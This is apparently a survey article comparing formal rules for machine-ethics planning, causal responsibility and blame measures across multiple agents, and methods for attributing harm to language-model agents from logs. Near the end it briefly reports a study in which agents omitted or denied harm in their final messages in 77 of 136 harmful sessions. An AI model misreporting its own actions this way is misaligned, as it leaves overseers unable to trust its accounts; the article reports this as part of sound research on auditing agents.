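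The definition also covers only effects of the agent's own actions. Suppose the speaker factory's owner sells bottled water and launches production so that the villagers will have to buy it. The outage is a means to the sales, but the launch only produces waste, and an exogenous event cuts off the water. No action in the plan has the outage as an effect, so there is nothing to delete and the plan passes. This matters because Sarmiento and colleagues recommend giving actions only their immediate effects, as the factory model does. Allowing deletions from exogenous events too would fix this without changing the verdict on the lever.

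Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, instead test whether the agent could still achieve the goal if the things or people involved in an effect were removed. Without the big man, the trolley would kill the five, so harming him is a means however many variables describe him. Without the man on the side track, pulling the lever would still save the five, so harming him is not a means. This test handles closeness better, but it can wrongly classify a harm as a means. If the medicine factory's goal is for the villagers to get their medicines, removing the villagers defeats the goal, so the outage would count as a means of supplying them. Lindner and colleagues also object that the test ignores combinations of actions.

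Their own test has to consider deleting effects in combination, as they show with two examples about lighting. In one, a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that an object in the room is visible. Both actions have the effect "the room is lit". Deleting that effect from only one action leaves the object visible, so the test must delete it from both to show that the light was a means.

The test must try deleting each subset of the effect's occurrences, because deleting all of them at once can give the wrong answer, as the other example shows. Pressing a switch makes "pressed" true, and an exogenous event then toggles the light and resets the switch. Suppose the light is off at the start, the plan presses the switch twice, and the goal is for the light to be off. Deleting both "pressed" effects leaves the light off, so the goal is still met, but deleting only one leaves the light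 on.

### The double-effect rule

The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, permits some harmful acts if the harm is only a side effect of something good. In the version by Lindner and colleagues, a plan is permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. No action in the plan has negative utility.
2. At least one goal fact has positive utility.
3. No goal fact has negative utility.
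4. No harmful fact in the final state is a means to the goal.
5. The total utility of the final state is positive.

Pulling the lever meets all five conditions. For example, the action is neutral, the goal of saving five people is good, and the total utility is 4. Pushing the man has the same total utility but breaks two conditions. It breaks the first because the modeller gave pushing a utility of −1, and the fourth because the man's death is a means of saving the five.

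Whether a plan meets the last condition depends on where the modeller sets the zero of the utility scale. With the utilities used earlier for the factories (−3 for "no water", −5 for "no medicines" and zero for everything else), no plan can have a positive total. If we give "medicines available" a utility of 5 instead of giving its absence −5, every comparison between outcomes stays the same. But launching the medicines when no repair is possible now has a total of 5 − 3 = 2, so the double-effect rule permits it.

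A computer can quickly check every condition except the fourth. As with the do-no-harm rule, a short proof can show that a plan breaks the fourth condition. The proof consists of a harmful fact, a goal fact and a set of deletions. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking the fourth condition alone is co-NP-complete, and so is checking the whole rule. The fifth condition is easier to check than the utilitarian rule because it concerns only the plan's own final state.

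The ban on instrumental harm forbids some plans that the do-no-harm rule permits. Lindner and colleagues give an abstract example, which we can picture as two open valves and a pump. Closing the second valve cuts off a village's water. At step 1, a timer starts the pump if both valves are in the same position, and closes the second valve either way. The agent's goal is to have the pump running, and it closes both valves at step 0.

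| What we delete | Valves when the timer acts | Pump running? | Village without water? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | both closed | yes | yes |
| the whole action | both open | yes | yes |
| only the closing of the second valve | one closed, one open | no | yes |

The village loses its water in every row, so the plan causes no avoidable harm. But in the last row, the harm counts as a means to the goal. I doubt this is what people mean by using harm as a means, because the agent could have reached its goal by doing nothing. Closing the second valve mattered only because the same action also closed the first.

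### Finding a permissible plan

A planner could generate ordinary plans and check each one until one passes. Benninger tried to do better by steering the search away from avoidable harm. He started from A*, a standard algorithm that always extends the most promising partial plan next. It ranks partial plans by their cost so far, *g*, plus an estimate *h* of the remaining cost. He added a moral penalty:

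f = g + ω · m + h

Here *m* is the largest number of harmful facts that any one shortened version of the partial plan would have avoided, and ω is a weight. The search delays a harmful partial plan but doesn't discard it, because a later action might undo the harm. When a plan reaches the goal, the program checks it against the full rule.

Benninger compared five methods on four problems from a modified version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes crates onto marked squares. In this version, the player could kill a cat by walking or pushing a crate onto its square, and a crate left on the railway line would crash a train. The time limit was an hour. The search times below, in seconds, are for runs that used a standard estimate of the remaining cost.

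| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan cost if the planner ignores harm | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of the permissible plan found | 10 | 9 | 22 | 22 |
| Compute *m* in full | 0.43 | 0.77 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
| Compute *m* in full, reusing earlier states | 5.22 | 0.31 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
| Stop at the first avoidable harm | 0.015 | 0.68 | 0.25 | over 3,600 |
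| Count harmful facts, avoidable or not | 0.011 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 775 |
| Search normally and check only finished plans | 0.010 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 809 |

The moral guidance hardly helped. On the hardest problem, an ordinary search that checked only finished plans took about as long as the best guided method, even though it had to reject thousands of plans. Each rejection was quick because the program tries the empty plan first, and the cat would have been unharmed if the agent had done nothing.

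Problem 4 is Problem 3 with an unavoidable train crash added at step 1. The planner found a plan of the same length, but the search took over a thousand times as long. The crash puts a harmful fact in the final state, so the program has to try all 4,194,304 subsets of a 22-step plan to confirm that the plan didn't cause that fact. A planner used where harm is already happening would often be slowed in this way.

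The Sokoban model also made the check less reliable. Each move is defined by particular squares, such as "move from square 1 to square 2". If we delete one move, the player is in the wrong place for the next, so the program skips that one too. In one of Benninger's examples, deleting a move should leave the player in position to push a crate off the railway line, which would show that the crash was avoidable. The program misses this because the remaining moves have become impossible. Rewriting the moves as "move right" or "push up" solves the problem, but preparing even this small example for the planner took 32.9 seconds instead of 0.07. He therefore ran the tests on the original model.

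### Learning not to be a cause

*Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) addresses an agent that learns from experience. In its example, Albert can camp at a safe spot, worth 10 points, or at an unsafe one, which is easier to reach and worth 20 but where his campfire will burn down the forest. He loses 100 points if the forest burns. A pyromaniac will eventually burn it down anyway, so camping safely yields a total of −90 and camping unsafely −80. An agent that maximises this total learns to start the fire.

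Herlau replaces the fixed penalty for a fire with one that depends on what caused it. The designer supplies a small causal model in which the forest burns if Albert camps unsafely or the pyromaniac strikes. After each fire, the program finds the fire's causes with an earlier version of the Halpern-Pearl definition and calculates how far the agent is to blame for each cause. It then multiplies the 100 points by the highest result.

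The agent has to learn which causes it controls. It can't just look at how often the pyromaniac strikes, because a simulated run ends when the forest burns, and an agent that starts the fire first would seem to have stopped him. Herlau therefore defines blame by how much an action hastens an event:

blame = 1 − T(*a*) / T⁺

T(*a*) is the expected number of steps until the event if the agent takes action *a*. T⁺ is the longest delay the agent could have achieved, including by choosing differently earlier. An agent that takes a catastrophic action is still to blame for it even if it behaves perfectly afterwards. But a driver who is usually reckless is not to blame for an accident on a day when he drives safely.

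In the simulation, the agent learned a blame of 0.989 for its own unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's fire. Unsafe camping is then worth about 20 − 98.9 = −78.9, and safe camping about 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. The trained agents camped safely and averaged −90.0 under the original scoring, compared with −80.0 for agents trained with ordinary learning.

However, the experiment doesn't really test the Halpern-Pearl definition. If the agent burns the forest, the run usually ends before the pyromaniac strikes, so the causal model records only one fire-starter, and the but-for test would also identify the agent as a cause. A test with two simultaneous fires, like the joint launch, would be more informative.

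Herlau describes the method as learning under a constraint, but a large enough reward can still outweigh the blame. If unsafe camping were worth more than about 109 points, the agent would burn down the forest. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a stricter approach, which looks for the most rewarding policy among those that satisfy a set of logical norms. A norm might require the agent to reach its goal while avoiding a pit with probability at least 0.5. No reward can compensate for breaking a norm, but somebody must decide which probabilities are acceptable.

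### When moral theories disagree

The rules of Lindner and colleagues assume that the effects of each action and the moral rule to follow are known. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) drops both assumptions. In its main example, a diabetic named Hal has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In a simplified version, his next delivery is two hours away.

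| | Hal waits | Hal steals the insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Both survive | 16% | 60% |
| Only Hal dies | 84% | 15% |
| Only Carla dies | 0% | 15% |
| Both die | 0% | 10% |
| Expected utility at −10 per death | −8.4 | −5 |

A utilitarian would steal the insulin, while someone with an absolute rule against stealing would wait. To choose between these options, Kolker and colleagues use hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The planner evaluates the decision in hindsight from each possible outcome. For each moral theory, it counts an outcome against the decision if another choice could have led to a better outcome by that theory's standards and already looked better when Hal had to choose. The planner adds up the probabilities of these outcomes for each theory and picks the option with the lowest total.

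If Hal waits, his choice is open to utilitarian criticism in every outcome where he dies, and the probabilities of those outcomes add up to 0.84. If he steals, his choice is open to criticism under the rule against stealing in every outcome, so the total is 1. The planner chooses waiting because it has the lower total. If the people responsible for the system rank utility above the rule against stealing, the criticism of stealing no longer counts, and the planner chooses stealing.

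Kolker and colleagues also tested a larger version with 20 ten-minute steps, in which Hal might be arrested or leave money for Carla. The planner stole the insulin when both lives had equal rank, but waited when Carla's life came first. Adding a ban on stealing with the same rank as the two lives didn't change the decision to steal but raised the total criticism from 0.109 to 0.237.

The method always returns a policy, even if every option is open to criticism, whereas a strict constraint may leave the planner with no policy to choose. But the number of outcomes to compare can grow exponentially, and Kolker and colleagues recommend their algorithm only for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny.

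### What these rules allow

A rule against causing harm always permits doing nothing, even when a simple action would save someone. The Asimovian rule removes this permission, but it is harder to check and forbids every option in both trolley cases. The double-effect rule can also forbid doing nothing. If the bystander leaves the lever alone, the total utility is −4, which violates the fifth condition. Doing nothing in the footbridge case also has a total utility of −4, so the rule permits neither option there. A planner that does nothing when it finds no permissible plan would then do nothing even though the rule forbids it.

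Designers can also give the agent a reason to act. *RLVP* (2026) reports training language-model agents with a reward for completing a task and a penalty for harmful steps, such as changing something without first reading it. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, a small model trained this way took about a sixth as many harmful actions as one trained only on outcomes. It took roughly as many actions overall, so it hadn't become passive. But neither model completed many of the tasks, so the result is weak evidence on whether the penalty makes a capable agent less useful. This approach also requires somebody to specify in advance which steps are harmful.

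A rule based on avoidable harm has a different weakness: it lets an agent do any damage that others would otherwise do. The proposed fix forbids the agent from being an actual cause of harm, as defined by the NESS test or a definition like the one Herlau uses. In the joint launch, this forbids the medicine factory from starting. If the speaker factory starts anyway, the village still loses its water and the patients also lose their medicines. With the earlier utilities, the outcome is −8 instead of −3.

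The medicine agent can avoid this loss by waiting one step, because the launches are then staggered and the medicine launch isn't a cause. This is sensible if the speaker launch is certain, though the villagers may find it too convenient. When both agents follow the stricter rule, it does much better than the avoidable-harm rule, since neither agent will pollute the lake first and the village keeps its water.

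The causal tests also ignore what an agent knew or could have foreseen. When a planner applies a rule in advance, it can only use its own action model. If that model wrongly represents the treatment plant as working, the rule will permit the medicine launch, and an investigator with the correct model will later find that the launch caused the outage. Bellot and colleagues define a version of expected causal harm that uses the agent's internal model. It is the probability, according to that model, that a decision would lead to harm, given that a baseline decision avoided it. To compute it, someone must find out what the model contains, which may not be possible from behaviour alone.

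Hypothetical retrospection deals with foresight more directly. Kolker and colleagues imagine a company that can either make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives. If it chooses the drug and the research fails, nobody can criticise the decision, because it was the better choice at the time. The method requires probabilities for all the important outcomes, which an ordinary action model doesn't supply. It also compares policies by the outcomes that follow them, whether or not the policies caused those outcomes. If the medicine agent is certain that the speaker factory will launch, the outage is equally likely whether or not the agent launches too. A theory based only on the water supply would then give no grounds for criticising the medicine launch, so the agent could again do harm that someone else was ready to do.

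## Dividing responsibility and blame among several agents

A planner that follows a rule against causing harm needs only a yes-or-no answer about each action. A court that has to split the cost of the outage between two factories, or a company deciding which of its agents to correct first, needs to know how much each one contributed. Several researchers have therefore tried to quantify each agent's part in a harm.

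### How far an action was from being decisive

Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility, an idea they first published in 2004. They start from the original Halpern-Pearl definition, which lets us suppose that other things had gone differently and then asks whether the harm depended on the action. If *k* is the smallest number of changes we have to suppose before it does, the action's degree of responsibility is

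1 / (k + 1).

A but-for cause needs no changes, so its degree is 1. An action that isn't a cause has degree 0.

Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before a supporter's own switch would change the result, so each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In the joint launch, we only need to suppose that the other factory stayed shut, so each launch has a degree of 1/2.

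| Case | Changes needed | Degree of each cause | Sum of the degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 vote | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 11–0 vote | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| Joint launch | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two launches that pollute the lake only together | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Wright's seven polluters, five of them needed | 2 | 1/3 | 7/3 |

The sums differ because each degree measures how close a single action came to being decisive, and six voters can all have been decisive at once. The degrees aren't shares of a fixed total, so anyone using them to divide a bill has to rescale them first.

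The degree also ignores the size of a change. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, one voter controls 1,000 votes, another controls one, and both support the winner. If the model allows the first voter to split the block, the second voter has a degree of 1/2, because one change (a 500–500 split) makes the single vote decisive. Similarly, a factory that discharges a thousand times the threshold and one that barely reaches it would each have a degree of 1/2 in a joint launch.

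In the staggered launch, the medicine launch isn't a cause and has degree 0. If the harm is "no water at step 5", the degree of the speaker launch depends on which settings the modeller allows. It is 1 if we can hold fixed the fact that the medicine waste never took the lake over the threshold, since holding a true fact fixed doesn't count as a change. This again relies on the impossible lake, and Chockler and Halpern let the modeller rule out such settings as unreasonable. If the modeller does so, we have to suppose that the medicine factory stayed shut, which is one change, and the degree falls to 1/2.

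Halpern's modified definition doesn't use hypothetical changes of this kind, so it needs another way of counting. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* uses 1/*k*, where *k* is now the number of events in the cause plus the number of facts held fixed. In the joint launch, the cause is the pair of launches, so each gets 1/2. In the staggered launch, the speaker launch alone is the cause, but one fact is held fixed, so it also gets 1/2. It seems wrong for the only launch that caused the outage to get the same score as one of two that caused it together.

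The original degree of responsibility is more convincing as a measure of redundancy. Chockler and Halpern point out that a system can survive some failures if no component has a high degree of responsibility for the system's working. If the highest degree is 1/3, for instance, the system can survive any two failures.

### What the agent believed

The degree of responsibility assumes that we know all the facts. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected, given what it believed before it acted:

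blame = Σ P(s) · responsibility in s,

where the sum runs over the situations *s* that the agent considered possible. They give the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. None of them knows who it is. The one with the bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

In the factory example, suppose the medicine agent assigns a 90% probability to the treatment plant working and a 50% probability to the speaker factory launching at the same time.

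| Situation the agent considers possible | Probability | Responsibility of the medicine launch | Contribution to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant works | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Plant broken, speaker factory launches | 0.05 | 1/2 | 0.025 |
| Plant broken, speaker factory stays shut | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The agent's degree of blame is 0.075, although its actual degree of responsibility in the joint launch is 1/2.

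The villagers' lawyer might reply that the plant had been out of order since the beginning of the month and that the agent should have checked. If we give the agent the beliefs it would have had after checking, its blame rises to 0.75. This is higher than its actual responsibility, because the agent didn't know that another factory would also be enough to cause the outage. Chockler and Halpern leave open whether to use the beliefs an agent had, should have had or has afterwards. They note that different legal theories have considered each relevant.

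An agent's degree of blame falls, awkwardly, when it expects others to cause the same harm. If ten factories could each pollute a lake alone, and each is certain that the other nine will pollute it too, each has a degree of blame of only 1/10. The numbers also leave out an agent's intentions and the alternatives it had, which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for a moral judgement.

### Tasks that team members didn't do

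*Team Plans* applies both measures to groups that have agreed on who does what. A team plan lists the tasks, the order in which to do them and the agent assigned to each. The translation into equations has two main rules:

- An agent performs a task if the task is possible and the agent intends to do it.
- A task is possible if the agents have performed some set of earlier tasks that establishes its preconditions, and no other task has undone them in the meantime.

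We consider only agents' intentions as causes. Suppose a cause and the facts held fixed contain *k* variables in total, and *m* of the variables in the cause are one agent's intentions. That agent's degree of responsibility is then *m*/*k*. If there are several causes, we take the highest value.

The example is a road upgrade in which one contractor lays cables and another then surfaces the road. If the cables are in place but nobody surfaces the road, the surfacing contractor's degree is 1. In a longer version, the surfacing contractor must also do a preparatory task before the cables can go in, and it does neither task. The cable contractor never gets to work, so we can't observe whether it would have laid the cables.

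| | Surfacing contractor | Cable contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Cable contractor was willing | 1 | 0 |
| Cable contractor was unwilling | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Here blame depends on an outside observer's beliefs, not the agents'. If the observer thinks there was a 30% chance that the cable contractor would have stayed away, the contractor's degree of blame is 0.1. *Team Plans* suggests presuming that agents intended to do their tasks unless there is evidence against it, which would reduce the contractor's degree of blame to 0.

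In this example, the degrees do sum to one. This holds for every failed plan in which each task's preconditions can be established in only one way. Such a failure has a single cause, made up of all the tasks that agents were unwilling to do, and each of those tasks belongs to one agent.

The equations also contain no "not", which makes the computation easier. Holding facts fixed never helps to reveal a cause in such a model. We can find one cause in polynomial time by supposing that everybody was willing to do everything, then withdrawing each supposition in turn if the plan still succeeds without it. Computing degrees is still NP-complete in general, but it takes polynomial time if each task's preconditions can be established in only one way. These simplifications don't apply to the staggered launch, because waste can cross the threshold only if the lake is *not* already polluted.

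### Agents that act repeatedly and see only part of the situation

Agents in a team plan either do their tasks or don't, but those in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) act many times and adapt to what they see. Each agent has an information state, which summarises what it has observed and done, and a policy that gives the probability of each action in that state. To find out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic turn the model into equations with separate random inputs, keep those inputs at their actual values, change the action and run the model again.

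The existing definitions appear to handle policies badly in two examples. In one, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and always does so unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and leaves it alone at the second. The victim would have died even without the first poisoning, because the assassin would have acted at the second chance. The but-for cause is therefore, absurdly, the pair "poisoned it the first time and didn't poison it the second time".

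In the other example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in either the water or the wine, and an assassin sees the choice and poisons the other drink. Suppose the bodyguard chooses the water, so the assassin poisons the wine. If we keep the poison in the wine and move the antidote there, the victim lives, so the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death under the Halpern-Pearl definition. But the bodyguard could not have saved the victim, because the assassin would have switched drinks.

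Triantafyllou and colleagues start from a smallest set of actions whose change would have prevented the harm. An action in this set belongs to the cause if its agent would have had the same information in the altered history. Otherwise it belongs to the contingency, the background that also has to change. In the first example, the cause is now just the first poisoning. In the second, it is just the poisoning of the wine.

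This rule has an odd result for the staggered launch: the medicine agent's responsibility depends on whether it monitors the lake, even though its waste does the same damage either way. To save the water at step 5, we have to remove both launches. If the medicine agent monitors the lake, it would have seen clean water at step 2 in the altered history, so its launch belongs to the contingency and it has no responsibility. If it doesn't monitor the lake, its information is the same in both histories, so its launch is part of the cause.

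Triantafyllou and colleagues also change how responsibility is calculated from causes. Under the earlier measure, an assassin who would have tried again gets a degree of responsibility of 1/2, while one with no backup plan gets 1. Their measure removes this advantage by leaving an agent's own contingency actions out of *k*. It also averages over all the causes of the harm, instead of using only the one that gives the agent the highest degree.

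The definitions were tested on a card game for two teams of two. In each round, the players bid for a prize card, and the team with the higher combined bid wins its value. One team played by fixed rules, and whenever that team failed to win, the program searched for the cards that had caused the failure.

A five-round game that ended in a draw had 19 combinations of a cause and a contingency. One player could have won the game for the team by changing only its first card. The other needed one further change, but had more first cards that could have led to a win. The earlier measure, computed from the list of causes, gives the first player a degree of responsibility of 1 and the second 1/2. Averaging over all 19 combinations instead gives them about 0.3 and 0.6, which reverses the order.

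Triantafyllou and colleagues then analysed 250 games of four to eight rounds. In at least half of the six-round games, the Halpern-Pearl definition put two or more of the team's 12 actions in a cause when their own rule would have put them in the contingency. The but-for test did this with three or more actions. Correcting such differences changed the two players' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change ranged from 50% to 112% depending on the method. The choice of definition therefore matters in practice, but these results can't show which definition is right, because the researchers judged mistakes by their own standard.

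The experiments assumed known random inputs and policies, and they used exhaustive search. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising branches instead of trying every branch.

### Shares of a probability

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) divide responsibility into shares that add up to a total, using the Shapley value from game theory. For any group of agents J, let v(J) be the probability of the harm if the members of J stick to what they did and everyone else does their best to prevent it. An agent's responsibility is the average amount by which v rises when the agent joins the group, taken over every order in which the agents could join.

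In one example, two cars approach a junction on a snowy road, and neither brakes. Braking would have stopped the first car with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4.

| Cars that stick to not braking | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| both | 1 |
| first only | 0.6 |
| second only | 0.2 |
| neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

The first car's responsibility is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64. The second car's is ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The first car gets more because its brakes were more likely to work. The sum is 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the crash risk that nobody could have removed.

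Mu and Najib say they build on the NESS test, but they treat a group as sufficient if its choices guarantee the outcome, the reading Wright rejects. In the staggered launch, each launch guarantees no water at step 5, so each agent gets 1/2. The measure uses only what the agents chose and how likely the outcome was, so it can't reflect which factory's waste reached the lake first.

### Taking options away from someone else

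Cars and robots that share a space with people often affect them without any collision. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, measure how far one agent's movement limits another's choices. An action is an acceleration of a certain strength and direction, and it is feasible if it doesn't lead to a collision within a set time. Let V be the size of the second agent's set of feasible actions, given what the first agent did, and V* its size if the first agent had made the move that people would normally expect. The score is

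(V* − V) / V*,

limited to the range from −1 to 1. If a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and leaves 60% of the pedestrian's possible moves safe, when 80% would have been safe had it gone straight on, it scores 0.25. A robot that makes extra room gets a negative score, which George and colleagues call being courteous.

An agent that makes the expected move always scores 0 towards others, even if it runs into somebody. The simplest expected move is to keep the same speed and direction, but people expect a driver to slow down for someone ahead, so the modeller may need a more realistic norm. The score also has the weakness of the but-for test. If two robots block exactly the same moves, changing either robot's move alone gives the pedestrian no new options, so both score 0.

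### Harms for which nobody, or more than one agent, is responsible

Another way to judge an agent is by what it could have prevented. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) connect this approach to causal models by turning a causal model into a game. Each agent in the game sets one variable, in the order the equations require. Their main result is that a group's choices caused an outcome, in the Halpern-Pearl sense, if and only if the group had a strategy to prevent it while the other agents acted as the model prescribes.

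Their example is a car with an obstacle ahead and a distracted driver. A detector signals the obstacle, and a driving assistant brakes. Each caused the safe outcome, because either could have produced a crash by acting differently while the driver stayed distracted. In the joint launch, neither factory agent could have changed the outcome alone, but the two could have changed it together. The staggered launch is harder to analyze. If the medicine agent launches anyway, the speaker agent can't save the water at step 5, and the speaker agent's launch is a cause only if we also hold fixed something that no agent controls.

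*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) sets a stricter condition. An agent is responsible for a harm only if it had an action that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. If no agent meets this condition, there is a responsibility gap. If two or more agents meet it, responsibility is diffuse, and each can blame the others.

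If the lake becomes polluted only when both factories launch, either agent could have guaranteed clean water by not launching, so responsibility is diffuse. If one launch is enough to pollute the lake, neither agent could have guaranteed clean water alone, so there is a responsibility gap when both launch. Jiang and Naumov describe the same kind of gap in American clemency cases where a prisoner lives only if both a board and the governor support the petition. If both refuse, neither could have saved the prisoner alone.

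Making agents act in a known order sometimes closes a gap. Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires a woman and a man in matching costumes. They choose red, white and blue without consulting each other and are disqualified. If they choose at the same time, nobody could have prevented this. The order matters if each can see the earlier choices:

| Order | Who could have guaranteed a match? | Result |
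|---|---|---|
| All at once | nobody | gap |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles | diffusion |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann | neither |

No order of decisions helps in the clemency case or the factory case. If the speaker factory's agent decides first, keeping that factory shut doesn't stop the medicine factory from launching later. Once the speaker factory has launched, the medicine factory's agent can't save the water either.

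Adding an inspector who acts last and can close both factories in time would remove the responsibility gap. But if the speaker factory stays shut and the medicine factory launches, the medicine agent and the inspector could each have guaranteed clean water, so responsibility is diffuse.

Jiang and Naumov prove how hard it is to check that a given procedure avoids gaps and diffusion, though they don't give a simple description of the procedures that avoid both. In the procedures they check, each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and a logical formula states which combinations of actions are harmful. A procedure has no gaps if, for every harmful run, there is an agent with an action that would have prevented the harm for every later choice of the others. This "for every, there is, for every" pattern makes ruling out gaps Π₃-complete. Ruling out diffusion has one layer fewer and is Π₂-complete.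 Ruling out both at once is also only Π₂-complete, which they had not expected.

Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao studied procedures in which every agent acts at every step and sees everything. They found that such procedures avoid responsibility gaps exactly when every path includes a step at which some agent can guarantee either outcome. They call this an elected dictatorship.

### The measures compared

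Most of the measures give each factory 1/2 for the joint launch alone. They differ more if we add the idle technician, who could have repaired the treatment plant in time to clean the medicine factory's waste. The table gives the scores of the speaker agent, the medicine agent and, where there is one, the technician.

| Measure | Joint launch | Joint launch with idle technician | Staggered launch, no water at step 5 |
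|---|---|---|---|
| Original degree, 1/(k + 1) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| Modified degree, 1/k | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 0 |
| Triantafyllou and colleagues, average over causes | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 if the medicine agent monitors the lake; otherwise 1/2, 1/2 |
| Mu and Najib, Shapley value | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Jiang and Naumov, guaranteed prevention | nobody | nobody | nobody |

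With the technician included, the two degrees are the same for all three agents, because each is one change away from being decisive. The average and the Shapley value give the speaker agent more, since its launch was enough alone, while the medicine launch also needed the technician's inaction. These two measures seem a better basis for dividing a bill. If a court rescaled the degrees instead, it would charge the technician a third of the cost, the same as each factory.

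The degrees do better than the Shapley value for the staggered launch, because the Shapley value would assign the medicine factory half the cost of an outage that its waste didn't cause. We could avoid this by first using the NESS search to find the causes in the trace, then dividing the cost only among the agents whose actions or omissions it finds. The speaker factory would then pay for the whole outage in the staggered launch, and the shares for the joint launch wouldn't change.

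The last row shows that a responsibility gap can come from the definition as much as from the situation. Under the NESS test, both launches caused the outage in the joint case, so there is no gap in causal responsibility, but there can still be a gap in blame. If the medicine factory launched alone and its agent had good reason to be 99% sure that the treatment plant worked, the launch has a degree of responsibility of 1, but the agent's degree of blame is at most 0.01.

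## Attributing harm to language-model agents from their logs

Computing any of these degrees and shares requires working out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. An investigator can do this for a planner from its action model, but a language-model agent has no such model. It is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses which tool to use next, such as a shell, a mailbox or a payment system, and acts on the results. Nobody has written down the preconditions and effects of its decisions, and it may decide differently the next time it faces the same situation. An investigator therefore has to use the log and reruns of the agents to estimate what would have happened.

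### What the log must contain

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service and sends an email. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it shouldn't have. If the log shows only that the agent called a database, without the query or the data returned, nobody can tell where the information came from. The log also needs to include failed attempts and approvals. A policy check may have blocked an earlier version of the email, and a person may then have approved a modified one. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can check whether the agent had permission.

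To attribute the harm, we also need to know who set the action in motion. Nian and colleagues define a responsibility chain for each action, which runs from the component that carried it out back to the person or organisation that originally asked for it. They propose two measures of how much of this chain a log preserves:

- **Attribution completeness** is the fraction of relevant actions for which we can recover the whole chain.
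- **Attribution chain depth** is the average number of members we can recover, counting back from the component that carried out the action and stopping at the first gap.

Suppose a user asks agent A for help, and A emails the user's client and tells agent B to query an outside service. The log lists the user and A for the email, but only B for the query. Completeness is 1/2, because one of the two chains is complete, and depth is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. If the log also listed the user for the query but still left out A, neither number would change. Depth is hard to interpret without knowing the chains' full lengths, since an average of 2 is perfect for chains of two but poor for chains of five.

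Nian and colleagues tested a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. It delayed calls by a median of 8.3 milliseconds and produced signed records, but the records identified only the component that made the call and its session, not the full chain. For cases where the log is missing, they describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes. In groups of four to six agents, this method attributed 82% to 87% of the text fragments to the right agent. In a harder test without agent identifiers, it attributed 22% to 24% correctly, compared with at most 4% for other methods. They have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

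Even a complete chain shows only who passed work to whom. It doesn't establish causation, because B might have queried the service without A's instruction. To test this, we have to rerun the episode, which requires more information. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the exact version of each model, the random seed, the sampling settings and every tool response. A replay can then use the recorded responses instead of sending the email again. However, an agent that behaves differently in the replay may send a tool a new request, and the log won't contain the response.

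An agent's own account is a poor substitute for analyzing its logs. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built on the model Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in their final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

### Naming a culprit without rerunning anything

The cheapest way to attribute a failure is to give the log to a language model and ask which agent made the decisive mistake, and at which step. Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025, tests this on 184 logs. According to Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, the best methods in the original study named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. They repeated the test with a single open-weight model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and added a method of their own that considers each agent's duties:

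| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 41.3% | 25.5% |
| Go through the log step by step | 51.1% | 30.4% |
| Repeatedly halve the log | 41.8% | 33.7% |
| Consider the structure of the log and each agent's duties | 40.8% | 32.1% |

The best step accuracy is more than twice the original figure, but agent accuracy hasn't improved. All four results come from one model, so they don't show how well the strongest systems or more specialised methods can perform.

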